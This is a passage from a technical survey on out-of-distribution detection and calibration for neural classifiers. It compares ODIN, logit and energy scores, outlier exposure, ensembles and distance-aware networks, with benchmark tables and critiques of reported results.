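| Newspaper text, word tagging | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text, word tagging | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

As the last column shows, a network rarely spreads probability evenly across the classes when given an unfamiliar input, because the softmax uses exponentials and turns a modest lead in the logits into a high probability. The ranking still works, as it does with random noise, because familiar inputs usually score even higher. The method performed poorly on weblogs, whose style is close to that of newspapers.

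*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing that a model of p(y|x) can detect unfamiliar inputs without a model of p(x). Five years after their baseline appeared, the survey still described it as hard to beat.

### ODIN

The best-known early improvement is ODIN, which Liang and colleagues designed for image classifiers. It has three steps:

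1. Divide the logits by a large temperature T, usually 1,000, and compute the top softmax probability S(x; T).
2. Change every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises that probability: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
3. Run the network on the changed image x̃ and accept the input as familiar if S(x̃; T) exceeds a threshold.

The predicted class still comes from the original image, so accuracy doesn't change. The second step reverses a known method that fools networks by slightly changing pixels to lower the correct class's score.

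The change in the pixels raises the score of every image, but not by the same amount. For small ε,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · Σᵢ |∂ log S(x; T)/∂xᵢ|

where the sum runs over all pixel values. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones with the same score. If it is twice as large, the logarithm of the score rises twice as much, which separates two images that had tied. When ε is too large, the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

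The results below are for DenseNet, a convolutional network, and show the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% threshold (FPR95).

| Training classes | Unfamiliar images | Confidence | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
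| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

ODIN nearly solved some of the easier tasks but barely helped on the hardest. In the last row, an image of a red pepper, a class absent from the training data, produced logits much like those of an apple, and temperature scaling and small changes to the pixels can do little to separate the two.

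### Why detection and calibration need different temperatures

The top softmax probability is 1/Σⱼ exp(−(max z − zⱼ)/T). When T is large, each exponential is close to 1 − (max z − zⱼ)/T, so

S(x; T) ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (max z − mean z)/T)

Here max z is the largest logit, mean z is the average of all K logits, and K is the number of classes. Only max z − mean z varies between inputs, so it alone determines the ranking. Raising T further therefore has almost no effect. Liang and colleagues found little improvement beyond T = 100, and proved that, without the pixel step, the detection error approaches a constant as T grows.

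The ranking can differ from the one at T = 1, as it does for these two inputs to a three-class network:

| Input | Logits | Max z − mean z | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 2 | Confidence, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, −3 | 3.00 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.3343 |
| B | 3, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.3338 |

At T = 1, the confidence for A depends almost entirely on how close its second-highest logit is to its highest. If A's third logit were −1 instead of −3, its confidence would fall by only 0.001. At T = 1,000, all the logits count equally, and A's very low third logit gives it a higher score than B.

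Liang and colleagues found that familiar images often have a second logit close to the highest one. For a photograph of a dog, their CIFAR-10 network gave similarly high logits to "dog" and "cat" and much lower ones to "car" and "truck". An unfamiliar image more often had one high logit, with the rest close together. At a low softmax temperature, the high second logit lowers a familiar image's detection score, and a high temperature removes most of this effect.

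The results are useless as probabilities, though, because at T = 1,000 the top probability of a ten-class network is close to 0.10 for every input. The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 is right about 95% of the time, so its ECE would be about 85%. For many overconfident image networks, the calibration temperature is only about 2. The best temperature for detection can be hundreds of times higher because detection depends on how the scores rank inputs, not on their size.

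Even a temperature chosen for calibration can affect detection, since A overtakes B at a T of about 1.5. But with only two classes, no temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence, because confidence is σ(|z₁ − z₂|/T), which increases with the gap between the logits at every T. For the cat-dog classifier, ODIN's temperature scaling would therefore not affect detection without its input perturbation.

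### Settings tuned on unfamiliar images

Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar set to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, then tested the detector on the rest of that set. In real use, nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs in advance. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) object that most work on improving detectors for a fixed classifier relies on this kind of tuning. They consider such tests too lenient and allowed no tuning on unfamiliar images in their own.

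Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on one out-of-distribution dataset, tested it on others, and concluded that the choice of tuning set seemed unimportant. For DenseNet this is mostly true. Settings tuned only on random noise gave an FPR95 of 4.3% on cropped Tiny ImageNet images. The exception was tuning on cropped LSUN images, which raised FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet images from 7.5% to 14.9%.

ODIN's performance depended more on the tuning set with the Wide ResNet. On the cropped LSUN scenes, ODIN had an FPR95 of 21.8% with settings tuned on similar images, but 31.3% with settings tuned on resized Tiny ImageNet images. Plain confidence had an FPR95 of 35.0%, so tuning on the Tiny ImageNet images removed most of ODIN's advantage.

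All these sets are also quite different from CIFAR-10. When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN to separate 80 classes of CIFAR-100 from the other 20, the best temperature was 1 rather than 1,000 on all three networks they tried. Settings that work for noise and scenes may therefore be wrong for unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes.

### Maximum logit and energy

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed using the largest logit, max z, after finding that confidence works poorly as a detection score when a network has many similar classes. This score has nothing to tune. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives a photograph of a husky logits of 12 for "husky" and 12 for "malamute", and 0 for everything else. Its confidence is 0.50, because the two breeds share the probability. An unfamiliar image with one logit of 8 and the rest 0 gets a confidence of 0.75. The husky therefore scores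 as less familiar than this image by confidence, but as more familiar by maximum logit (12 versus 8).

On CIFAR-10, which has few similar classes, average AUROC was almost the same for confidence (90.1%) and the maximum logit (90.2%). For a ResNet-50 trained on the 365 scene types in Places365, using the maximum logit instead of confidence raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from a set of computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types absent from training, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 got slightly worse.

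The maximum logit also works for networks that can assign several labels to one photograph. These networks compute a separate probability for each class and have no softmax. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to one of them to use confidence as the detection score, AUROC fell by 19.6 percentage points.

The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

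E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score, normally with T = 1. The sum is the denominator of the softmax, which gives an exact relation between the three scores:

log(confidence) = max z − (−E(x))

For the inputs A and B, the scores are as follows.

| Input | Maximum logit | −E(x) | Difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
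| A | 5 | 5.31 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| B | 3 | 3.24 | −0.24 | 0.79 |

The maximum logit and the energy score both rank A well above B. Confidence depends only on the small difference between these two scores, and it ranks B above A. Liu and colleagues explain that confidence is a weak detection score because the subtraction partly cancels two quantities that both tend to be high for familiar inputs.

At T = 1, −E(x) is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000, so the two scores usually rank inputs similarly. −E(x) approaches the largest logit as T approaches zero, but as T grows it approaches the mean logit plus a constant, in which the largest logit has no more weight than any other. This explains why a high temperature, which helps ODIN, made the energy score worse when Liu and colleagues tried values up to 1,000.

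On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score lowered average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. It needed no tuning and did about as well as ODIN, which reached 35.7%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, the harder case, FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, so the energy score still accepted nearly three-quarters of the unfamiliar images.

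### What the softmax discards

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 7 to every logit of B leaves its probabilities unchanged but raises the maximum logit and −E(x) by 7. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, presents this sensitivity to a shared shift as the energy score's advantage over confidence. A high temperature can't recover the common level of the logits, because the shift also leaves max z − mean z unchanged.

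This common level of the logits is less clearly informative. Liu and colleagues argue that training with NLL lowers the energy of familiar inputs, and they describe energy as provably aligned with the density of the inputs. But the NLL depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't change when all the logits rise by the same amount, so the loss doesn't force the level to be higher where training data are dense.

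Ordinary training may make the mean logit, mean z, nearly the same for every input. The gradient of the NLL with respect to the logits sums to zero over the classes, so gradient descent on the NLL alone never changes the average of the last layer's class weights. Weight decay then shrinks that average toward zero. In such a network, the maximum logit ranks inputs almost the same way as max z − mean z, which is what ODIN uses at a high temperature.

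The main loss of information would then come from keeping only the top probability, which at T = 1 depends mostly on the gaps between the largest logit and the next largest ones. The full list of probabilities still preserves every difference between logits. According to *VOLTA* (2026), generalized entropy, a 2023 score that uses only softmax probabilities, outperformed the best post-hoc methods of its time.

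An example from Liu and colleagues is less persuasive than it looks for a similar reason. Their network gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, while −E(x) was 11.19 and 7.11. Both scores rank the pair correctly, and the much wider gap between the energy scores doesn't improve AUROC by itself. The improvement must come from pairs like A and B, which the two scores order differently.

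Some classes receive larger logits than others on familiar data even when the evidence for them is no stronger, so an unfamiliar image assigned to one of these classes can look more familiar than it should. To correct this bias, *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy, then combines the result with other signals.

### How the scores compare across networks

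*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes all four scores in a comparison on four ImageNet classifiers. The table gives AUROC averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin | DeiT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 74.0% | 88.9% | 81.3% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| ODIN | 79.4% | 93.7% | 80.7% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
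| Maximum logit | 79.4% | 93.7% | 80.9% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| Energy | 79.5% | 94.1% | 80.1% | 71.7% | 81.3% |

ODIN and the maximum logit perform almost identically, as expected if mean z is nearly constant and ODIN's pixel step contributes little. On ResNet-50 and ViT, all three alternatives beat confidence by about five points. On Swin and DeiT, two other transformers, confidence has the highest AUROC, and on DeiT it beats energy by eight points. When measured by FPR95, however, the maximum logit is slightly better than confidence on both models.

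DeiT has nearly the same architecture as ViT, so differences in training probably explain most of the reversal. Label smoothing, for example, limits the gaps between logits, and the maximum logit and energy scores depend on large gaps to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A score that works well on ResNets may not work well on another network, so anyone choosing a score should test it on the network they plan to use.

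Methods that also use the network's internal features, which contain information that the logits lose, did better on average. Ranking inputs by their distance to the nearest training examples in feature space gave an average AUROC of 86.2%, and the paper's own method, which also measures distances between features, reached 88.7%. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 80.1% for confidence, 68.4% for energy and 42.3% for the nearest-neighbor distance.

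Logit scores are still used because they are simple. *Catalyst* (2026) builds on the energy score, citing its simplicity, performance and wide use. Logit scores perform unevenly across architectures, and Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address this by rescaling the logits before scoring. Their method needs neither retraining nor access to the training data, and they report strong results on a variety of architectures.

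### A temperature for each input

Temperature scaling and ODIN both use one temperature, T, for all inputs. In 2024, Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues proposed adaptive temperature scaling (*ATS*), which computes a separate T for each input from the network's intermediate layers. The method is meant to give familiar inputs a low temperature and unfamiliar inputs a high one, without using any examples of unfamiliar inputs.

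For each layer, the method computes the average activation and looks up how unusual that value is among the training images. The answer is a p-value: the share of training images whose average activation is at least as extreme, counting both tails. The temperature combines the p-values p₁, p₂ and so on of all the layers:

T(x) = −2 · Σₗ log pₗ

With two layers, an input with p-values of 0.5 and 0.8 has a temperature of 1.8, and one with p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 has a temperature of 17. If the largest logit is 10 for both inputs, dividing by T(x) reduces it to 5.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second. T(x) can therefore change the ranking of inputs even with two classes, which a fixed temperature cannot do.

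These temperatures are not meant for calibration. On familiar inputs, the p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so each layer adds 2 to the temperature on average. With 20 layers, a typical familiar input has a temperature of about 40, which would make most networks badly underconfident.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 over eight sets of unfamiliar images fell from 78.5% to 31.2% for confidence and from 66.6% to 31.2% for the maximum logit. The final results are nearly the same because, under the large-T approximation, both scores depend mainly on the largest logit divided by T(x). Using the temperature alone as a score gave an FPR95 of 40.5%, so the layers and the logits both contribute.

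Most of the improvement was on images very unlike the training data. With confidence as the score, FPR95 fell from 81.6% to 6.2% on handwritten digits but rose from 82.3% to 87.0% on scenes from Places365. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the increase to the similarity between these scenes and the CIFAR images.

On ImageNet, FPR95 fell by only about eight points on average across the methods tested, and the strongest methods improved little. The energy score's AUROC fell from 85.5% to 79.9%, probably because energy at high temperatures depends mainly on the mean logit instead of the largest one.

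### Recalibration that preserves detection

Adaptive temperature scaling sacrifices calibration to improve detection. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, instead look for a correction that improves calibration without harming detection. They start from the fact that temperature scaling with T above 1 shrinks every gap between two logits, which raises the entropy of every prediction. More flexible corrections may widen some gaps and so make the network more certain about some unfamiliar inputs.

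Their method first fits an ordinary temperature T. It then replaces the straight line z/T with a curve whose slope at each logit z is

(1/T) · σ(−a(z − b))

Because σ is always between 0 and 1, the slope never exceeds 1/T. No gap between logits is larger than under temperature scaling, and the predicted class stays the same. The values of a and b are chosen to minimize the NLL on held-out data. When a is positive, the curve flattens for large logits, which reduces the highest ones most.

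Qian and colleagues tested the method on five networks trained on CIFAR-100, using entropy as the detection score and house numbers and photographs of classrooms as unfamiliar images. The curve had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on every network. Its AUROC was about the same, so the paper's statement that the curve has an advantage in both tasks is too strong. The results do show that a method can improve calibration without making detection worse.

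Limiting the slope improved detection. Without the limit, ECE was about the same but AUROC was lower, and on one network detection was slightly worse than with no correction. On another network, the curve without the limit lowered the entropy of 60% of the house-number images. Tightening the limit further did not keep improving detection. The curve raised the entropy of unfamiliar images slightly more than temperature scaling did, but AUROC was no higher, because detection improves only if their entropy rises relative to that of familiar images.

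## Training one classifier for calibration and detection

Some methods change training so that a single network gives calibrated confidence on familiar inputs and can detect unfamiliar ones. Most improved both ECE and detection over ordinary training in their first published tests. However, they somewhat reduce accuracy, increase computation or weaken robustness to covariate shift, and in comparisons from 2026 the best detectors were not the best-calibrated networks.

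### Uniform outputs on generated images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add a term to the training loss that penalizes confident outputs on unfamiliar inputs:

loss = E_in[−log p(y|x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ p(·|x))]

E_in is an average over labeled training examples and E_out an average over unfamiliar inputs. U gives every class a probability of 1/K, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the network's output equals U. For an image of an airplane, a confidence of 0.5 gives the cat-dog classifier a penalty of 0, a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.51, and a confidence of 0.99 gives 1.61.

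Choosing the unfamiliar inputs is difficult. Lee and colleagues first tried the loss on two classes of points in a square 100 units wide. When they trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, the network was still overconfident close to the two classes. When they drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square around the classes, the network had low confidence everywhere except near the training points, including in regions where it had seen no outliers. They concluded that outliers close to the training data are the most useful for training.

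For images, Lee and colleagues obtain such outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real training images. A standard generator learns to imitate the training data. They add the KL term to its loss, which favors images for which the classifier gives all classes similar probabilities. The discriminator still penalizes images that look nothing like the training data, so the generated images should lie at the edge of the training distribution. Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier.

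The table gives results for a 13-layer convolutional network. The unfamiliar images are scenes from the LSUN collection, and the detection score is confidence.

| Training data | Loss | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 18.45% | 7.07% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence loss with GAN | 14.62% | 6.19% | 60.9% |
| House numbers | Cross-entropy | 5.30% | 2.80% | 53.7% |
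| House numbers | Confidence loss with GAN | 5.13% | 1.39% | 1.1% |

Accuracy did not fall, and calibration improved modestly. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling alone reduced ECE far more than the new loss did, though combining the two worked best. The detection results are optimistic because Lee and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each unfamiliar set, using 1,000 of its images.

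### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replace the generated images with a large, varied collection of real ones. For a classifier, their loss is

loss = E_in[−log p(y|x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x)]

The second term equals the KL term of Lee and colleagues plus the constant log K, so the two methods have the same objective and differ only in where the outliers come from. With ten classes, the term is 2.30 for a uniform output and 4.15 when one class gets a probability of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

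The CIFAR classifiers used small photographs from the web as outliers, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. The text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia. Hendrycks and colleagues usually trained a finished image network for ten more passes with λ = 0.5. They chose λ using noise and distorted training images, so the test sets remained unseen. The table shows AUROC with confidence as the score, averaged over many unfamiliar datasets.

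| Training data | Before | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Places365 scenes | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% |

Hendrycks and colleagues also retested the GAN method without tuning it to each unfamiliar set. On CIFAR-10, it raised average AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and adding outlier exposure raised the same network's average to 97.2%.

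Variety in the outliers matters more than their number. A sample of 50,000 web images worked nearly as well as the full collection, but using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. Training images distorted with noise did not help either, because the network memorized the noise pattern and detected nothing else. The averages in the table include weak results on the hardest cases. The CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and the scene classifier's AUROC on scene types absent from training rose from 61.5% to 63.1%.

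To measure calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and counted every answer on an unfamiliar image as wrong. They fitted each network's temperature on familiar images. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, computed like the ECE but with about 100 predictions per bin, fell from 12.6% to 5.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 11.3% to 6.5% for CIFAR-100. The test is sensible for a system that will receive both kinds of input, but it reveals little about calibration on familiar images alone, since lower confidence on the unfamiliar half would reduce the gap by itself.

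A network that minimized the loss perfectly would be underconfident on familiar inputs wherever outliers overlap with them. Its output would be a mixture of the true class probabilities and a uniform distribution. Meinke and Hein built this mixture into their classifier, but here the network has to learn it from examples. Suppose there are ten classes, one of which has a true probability of 0.95 at some input, and the density of outliers there, multiplied by λ, is a tenth of the density of the training data. The best output for that class is then (0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1)/1.1, or about 0.87. If a network is overconfident, lowering its confidence in this way can improve calibration, much as label smoothing does.

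### What outlier exposure costs

Outlier exposure seems to reduce accuracy very little on ordinary test images. The CIFAR-10 network of Hendrycks and colleagues had an error rate of 5.16% before the extra training and 5.27% after it. The loss of accuracy can be much larger under covariate shift. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure and found that it lowered accuracy on shifted inputs by more than 10%, although it improved detection on most sets with new classes. They argue that a network trained to be uncertain about a wide range of images will also be uncertain about unusual images of the classes it knows. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants the cat-dog classifier to recognize a blurred cat, and a test on clean images would not reveal it.

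Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise a second objection in *AOE*, which is that a school bus resembles a truck more than it resembles a cat, and a uniform target makes the network discard this information. Their method softens the network's own output on the outlier with a learned temperature between 1 and 10, then uses the result as the target. A second term pushes the softened output toward uniformity. The table shows AUROC for ResNet-18 networks, with confidence as the score for ordinary training.

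| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Softened targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Near | 83.3% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Far | 90.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

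In the ImageNet test, plain confidence from an ordinary network detected far inputs better than both methods, even though both had trained on images from the other 800 ImageNet classes. The large gains on near inputs for CIFAR are probably partly due to the choice of outliers, which were Tiny ImageNet images. One of the near test sets also came from Tiny ImageNet, though with different classes.

### Deep ensembles

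Training an ensemble does not require outlier examples. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend training about five networks on the same data with a proper score such as the NLL. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, as is common with decision trees, made the results worse because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

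Averaging the networks' probabilities lowers confidence when they disagree. Suppose three cat-dog networks see an airplane and give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. Their own confidences are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.87 on average, but the averaged probability of "cat" is only 0.6. In general, for M networks,

maxₖ (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k|x) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₘ(k|x)

The two sides are equal only if some class is the top choice of every network. On a clear photograph of a cat, all three would choose "cat", and averaging would not lower the confidence. Averaging helps detection as long as networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

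The same inequality explains how averaging affects calibration. Overconfident networks benefit because confidence falls while accuracy usually rises. If the members are calibrated, the ensemble's average confidence can't exceed their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members must be underconfident on average. Fitting a temperature to the averaged output can correct this. The more lasting drawback is that the computation for training and prediction grows with the number of networks, as does storage.

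### Ambiguity and disagreement

An averaged probability of 0.5 can mean that every network is undecided or that confident networks contradict each other. Entropy separates the two cases. With H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k) and p̄ for the averaged output,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement

The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which researchers identify with aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in the data themselves. The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It measures epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt about which model is correct given limited data. Two pairs of networks show the difference:

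| "Cat", network 1 | "Cat", network 2 | Entropy of average | Expected entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The first pair's input might be a blurred animal and the second pair's an airplane. Confidence is 0.5 in both cases, but the second pair's disagreement distinguishes the airplane from the animal.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement between plausible sets of weights is still about which label fits, not whether the input is familiar. Training on more ID data narrows the range of plausible weights, so the disagreement shrinks. With unlimited data it would vanish, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18. As the training set grew, the layer got worse at detecting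 OOD inputs, and its performance approached that of a layer with a single set of weights.

The argument is convincing for a last layer of this kind, because once its weights are fixed, so is its output for every possible input. It's weaker for deep ensembles. Training on photographs of cats and dogs doesn't determine what a whole network computes on photographs of airplanes, so networks with different starting weights may agree on all familiar images and still disagree elsewhere, though their training doesn't guarantee this disagreement.

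### Distance-aware networks

Two methods aim for similar benefits from a single network by making its output depend on the distance from the training data. The main obstacle is that a classifier can map an airplane to the same internal features as a cat, after which no later layer can tell them apart. Both methods limit how far the network can squeeze inputs together. In a ResNet, each block computes x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times any change in its input, with c below 1, then

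(1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x − x′‖

With c = 0.5, two inputs 10 units apart stay between 5 and 15 units apart. Spectral normalization enforces such limits by capping how much each layer's weights can stretch a signal. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such blocks could shrink a distance about a thousandfold. It also applies to distances between pixel values, which correspond only loosely to differences in content.

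The first method is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020). It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process whose logit variance grows with distance from the training features. As in a Bayesian last layer, a larger variance lowers confidence. The paper compared SNGP with a single network and an ensemble of ten on CIFAR-10. It measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar.

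| Method | ECE | AUPR, house numbers | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 2.3% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.0% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| SNGP | 1.8% | 0.99 | 0.91 |

SNGP detected unfamiliar images best and the ensemble was best calibrated. SNGP needed only one network, but the ensemble was also slightly more accurate.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduced DDU, which keeps the ordinary softmax for confidence. After training, DDU fits one bell-shaped distribution per class to the network's features and uses their combined density as the detection score. This score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average. Because the detector doesn't use the softmax, fitting a temperature doesn't affect it. An ambiguous animal should have high feature density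 and high softmax entropy, whereas an airplane should have low density whatever its entropy. On CIFAR-10, DDU and an ensemble of five networks both had an ECE below 1%. Both had an AUROC of about 98% for detecting house numbers. For detecting CIFAR-100 images, DDU's AUROC was about 91% and the ensemble's about 92%.

Feature density fails if the features of new and familiar classes overlap. When Li and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance separated images of those classes from images of dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing. Spectral normalization is meant to prevent such overlap, but it can't ensure that the network learns the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

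### Reading the logits as a density

The joint energy-based model (JEM) makes use of the common level of the logits, which the softmax ignores. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, interpret each logit zᵧ as an unnormalized log-probability of an image together with a label:

p(x, y) = exp(zᵧ)/Z, and therefore p(x) = Σₖ exp(zₖ)/Z

Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the usual softmax, so the classifier is unchanged. The model also defines a density p(x), whose logarithm is the energy score, −E(x), minus log Z. For example, adding 7 to every logit for an input multiplies its density by about 1,100.

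JEM minimizes −log p(y|x) − log p(x). The second term, which ordinary training omits, fits p(x) to the data. Nobody can compute Z for images, but JEM can estimate the gradient of this term without it, using samples from the model. Each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of generated ones. To generate an image, JEM starts from noise or an earlier sample and repeatedly changes the pixels to lower the energy, adding a little noise at each step.

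On CIFAR-100, JEM reduced ECE from about 22% to 5%, while accuracy fell from 74.2% to 72.2%. For out-of-distribution detection with CIFAR-10 networks, using confidence as the score, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.79 on photographs of celebrities' faces but fell from 0.93 to 0.89 on house numbers. The density that JEM adds was a worse detector than confidence on house numbers, with an AUROC of only 0.67. Generating samples also makes every update require many times more computation, and training can become unstable and break down.

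### Comparisons from 2026

*VOLTA* compares ten methods on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set. Its own method classifies an image by comparing the image's features with one learned prototype per class, then applies temperature scaling. The hyperbolic classifier in the table uses features in a curved space. The selected results are averages over three training runs.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
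|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic classifier | 0.861 | 9.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.856 | 4.5% |
| Dropout | 0.842 | 1.9% |
| VOLTA | 0.802 | 1.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.777 | 2.7% |

The best detector had one of the highest calibration errors, and the best-calibrated method ranked in the middle for detection. These results don't establish the fundamental trade-off that the paper claims. Dropout did well on both measures by these figures, although the paper's text puts its ECE above 4%. The hyperbolic classifier's detection score uses the gap between its two highest logits. Dividing all logits by a fitted temperature would shrink every gap by the same factor, so it could lower the ECE and leave the AUROC at 0.861. VOLTA also had the advantage of using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the other methods trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

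The most extreme case is LogitNorm, a training method from 2022 that divides the logit vector by its length before computing the loss. In tests by Wan and colleagues, it raised AUROC on far inputs from 90.7% to 96.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 77.8% to 81.5% for CIFAR-100. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* reports an ECE of 67.8% for a ResNet-50 trained with LogitNorm on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.95% for cross-entropy. Since the network was right on 70% of the images, it must have been severely underconfident, with an average confidence of only a few percent. The loss does not depend on the length of the logit vector, so training does not adjust that length to produce calibrated probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature well below 1 could correct their scale.

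## Whether better calibration brings better detection

Better calibration does not by itself make a network better at detecting wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs. Calibration and detection often improve together because some changes to a network help both. But several popular calibration methods make a network's mistakes harder to pick out, and a perfectly calibrated classifier can assign full confidence to its prediction for an input unlike anything in its training data.

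The argument that better calibration should improve detection depends on three assumptions, none of which holds in general. The reasoning is that a calibrated network has high confidence only where it is usually right. It is always wrong on an input from a new class, so its confidence there should be low, and a threshold on confidence should catch the input. The three assumptions are that calibrated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, that calibration on familiar inputs limits confidence on unfamiliar ones, and that doubt about the label is a sign of unfamiliarity.

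### Calibration without ranking

In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compare two imaginary models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

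| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 |
| NLL | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Brier score | 0.096 | 0.54 |
| AUROC, right against wrong predictions | 0.5 | 1 |

An investor who acts only on model B's predictions with a confidence of 0.6 is never wrong, but can choose from only 40% of the stocks. Model A covers every stock, but one in 20 of its predictions is wrong, and its confidence can't be used to identify which. Model A also has a better NLL and Brier score, mainly because it is right much more often.

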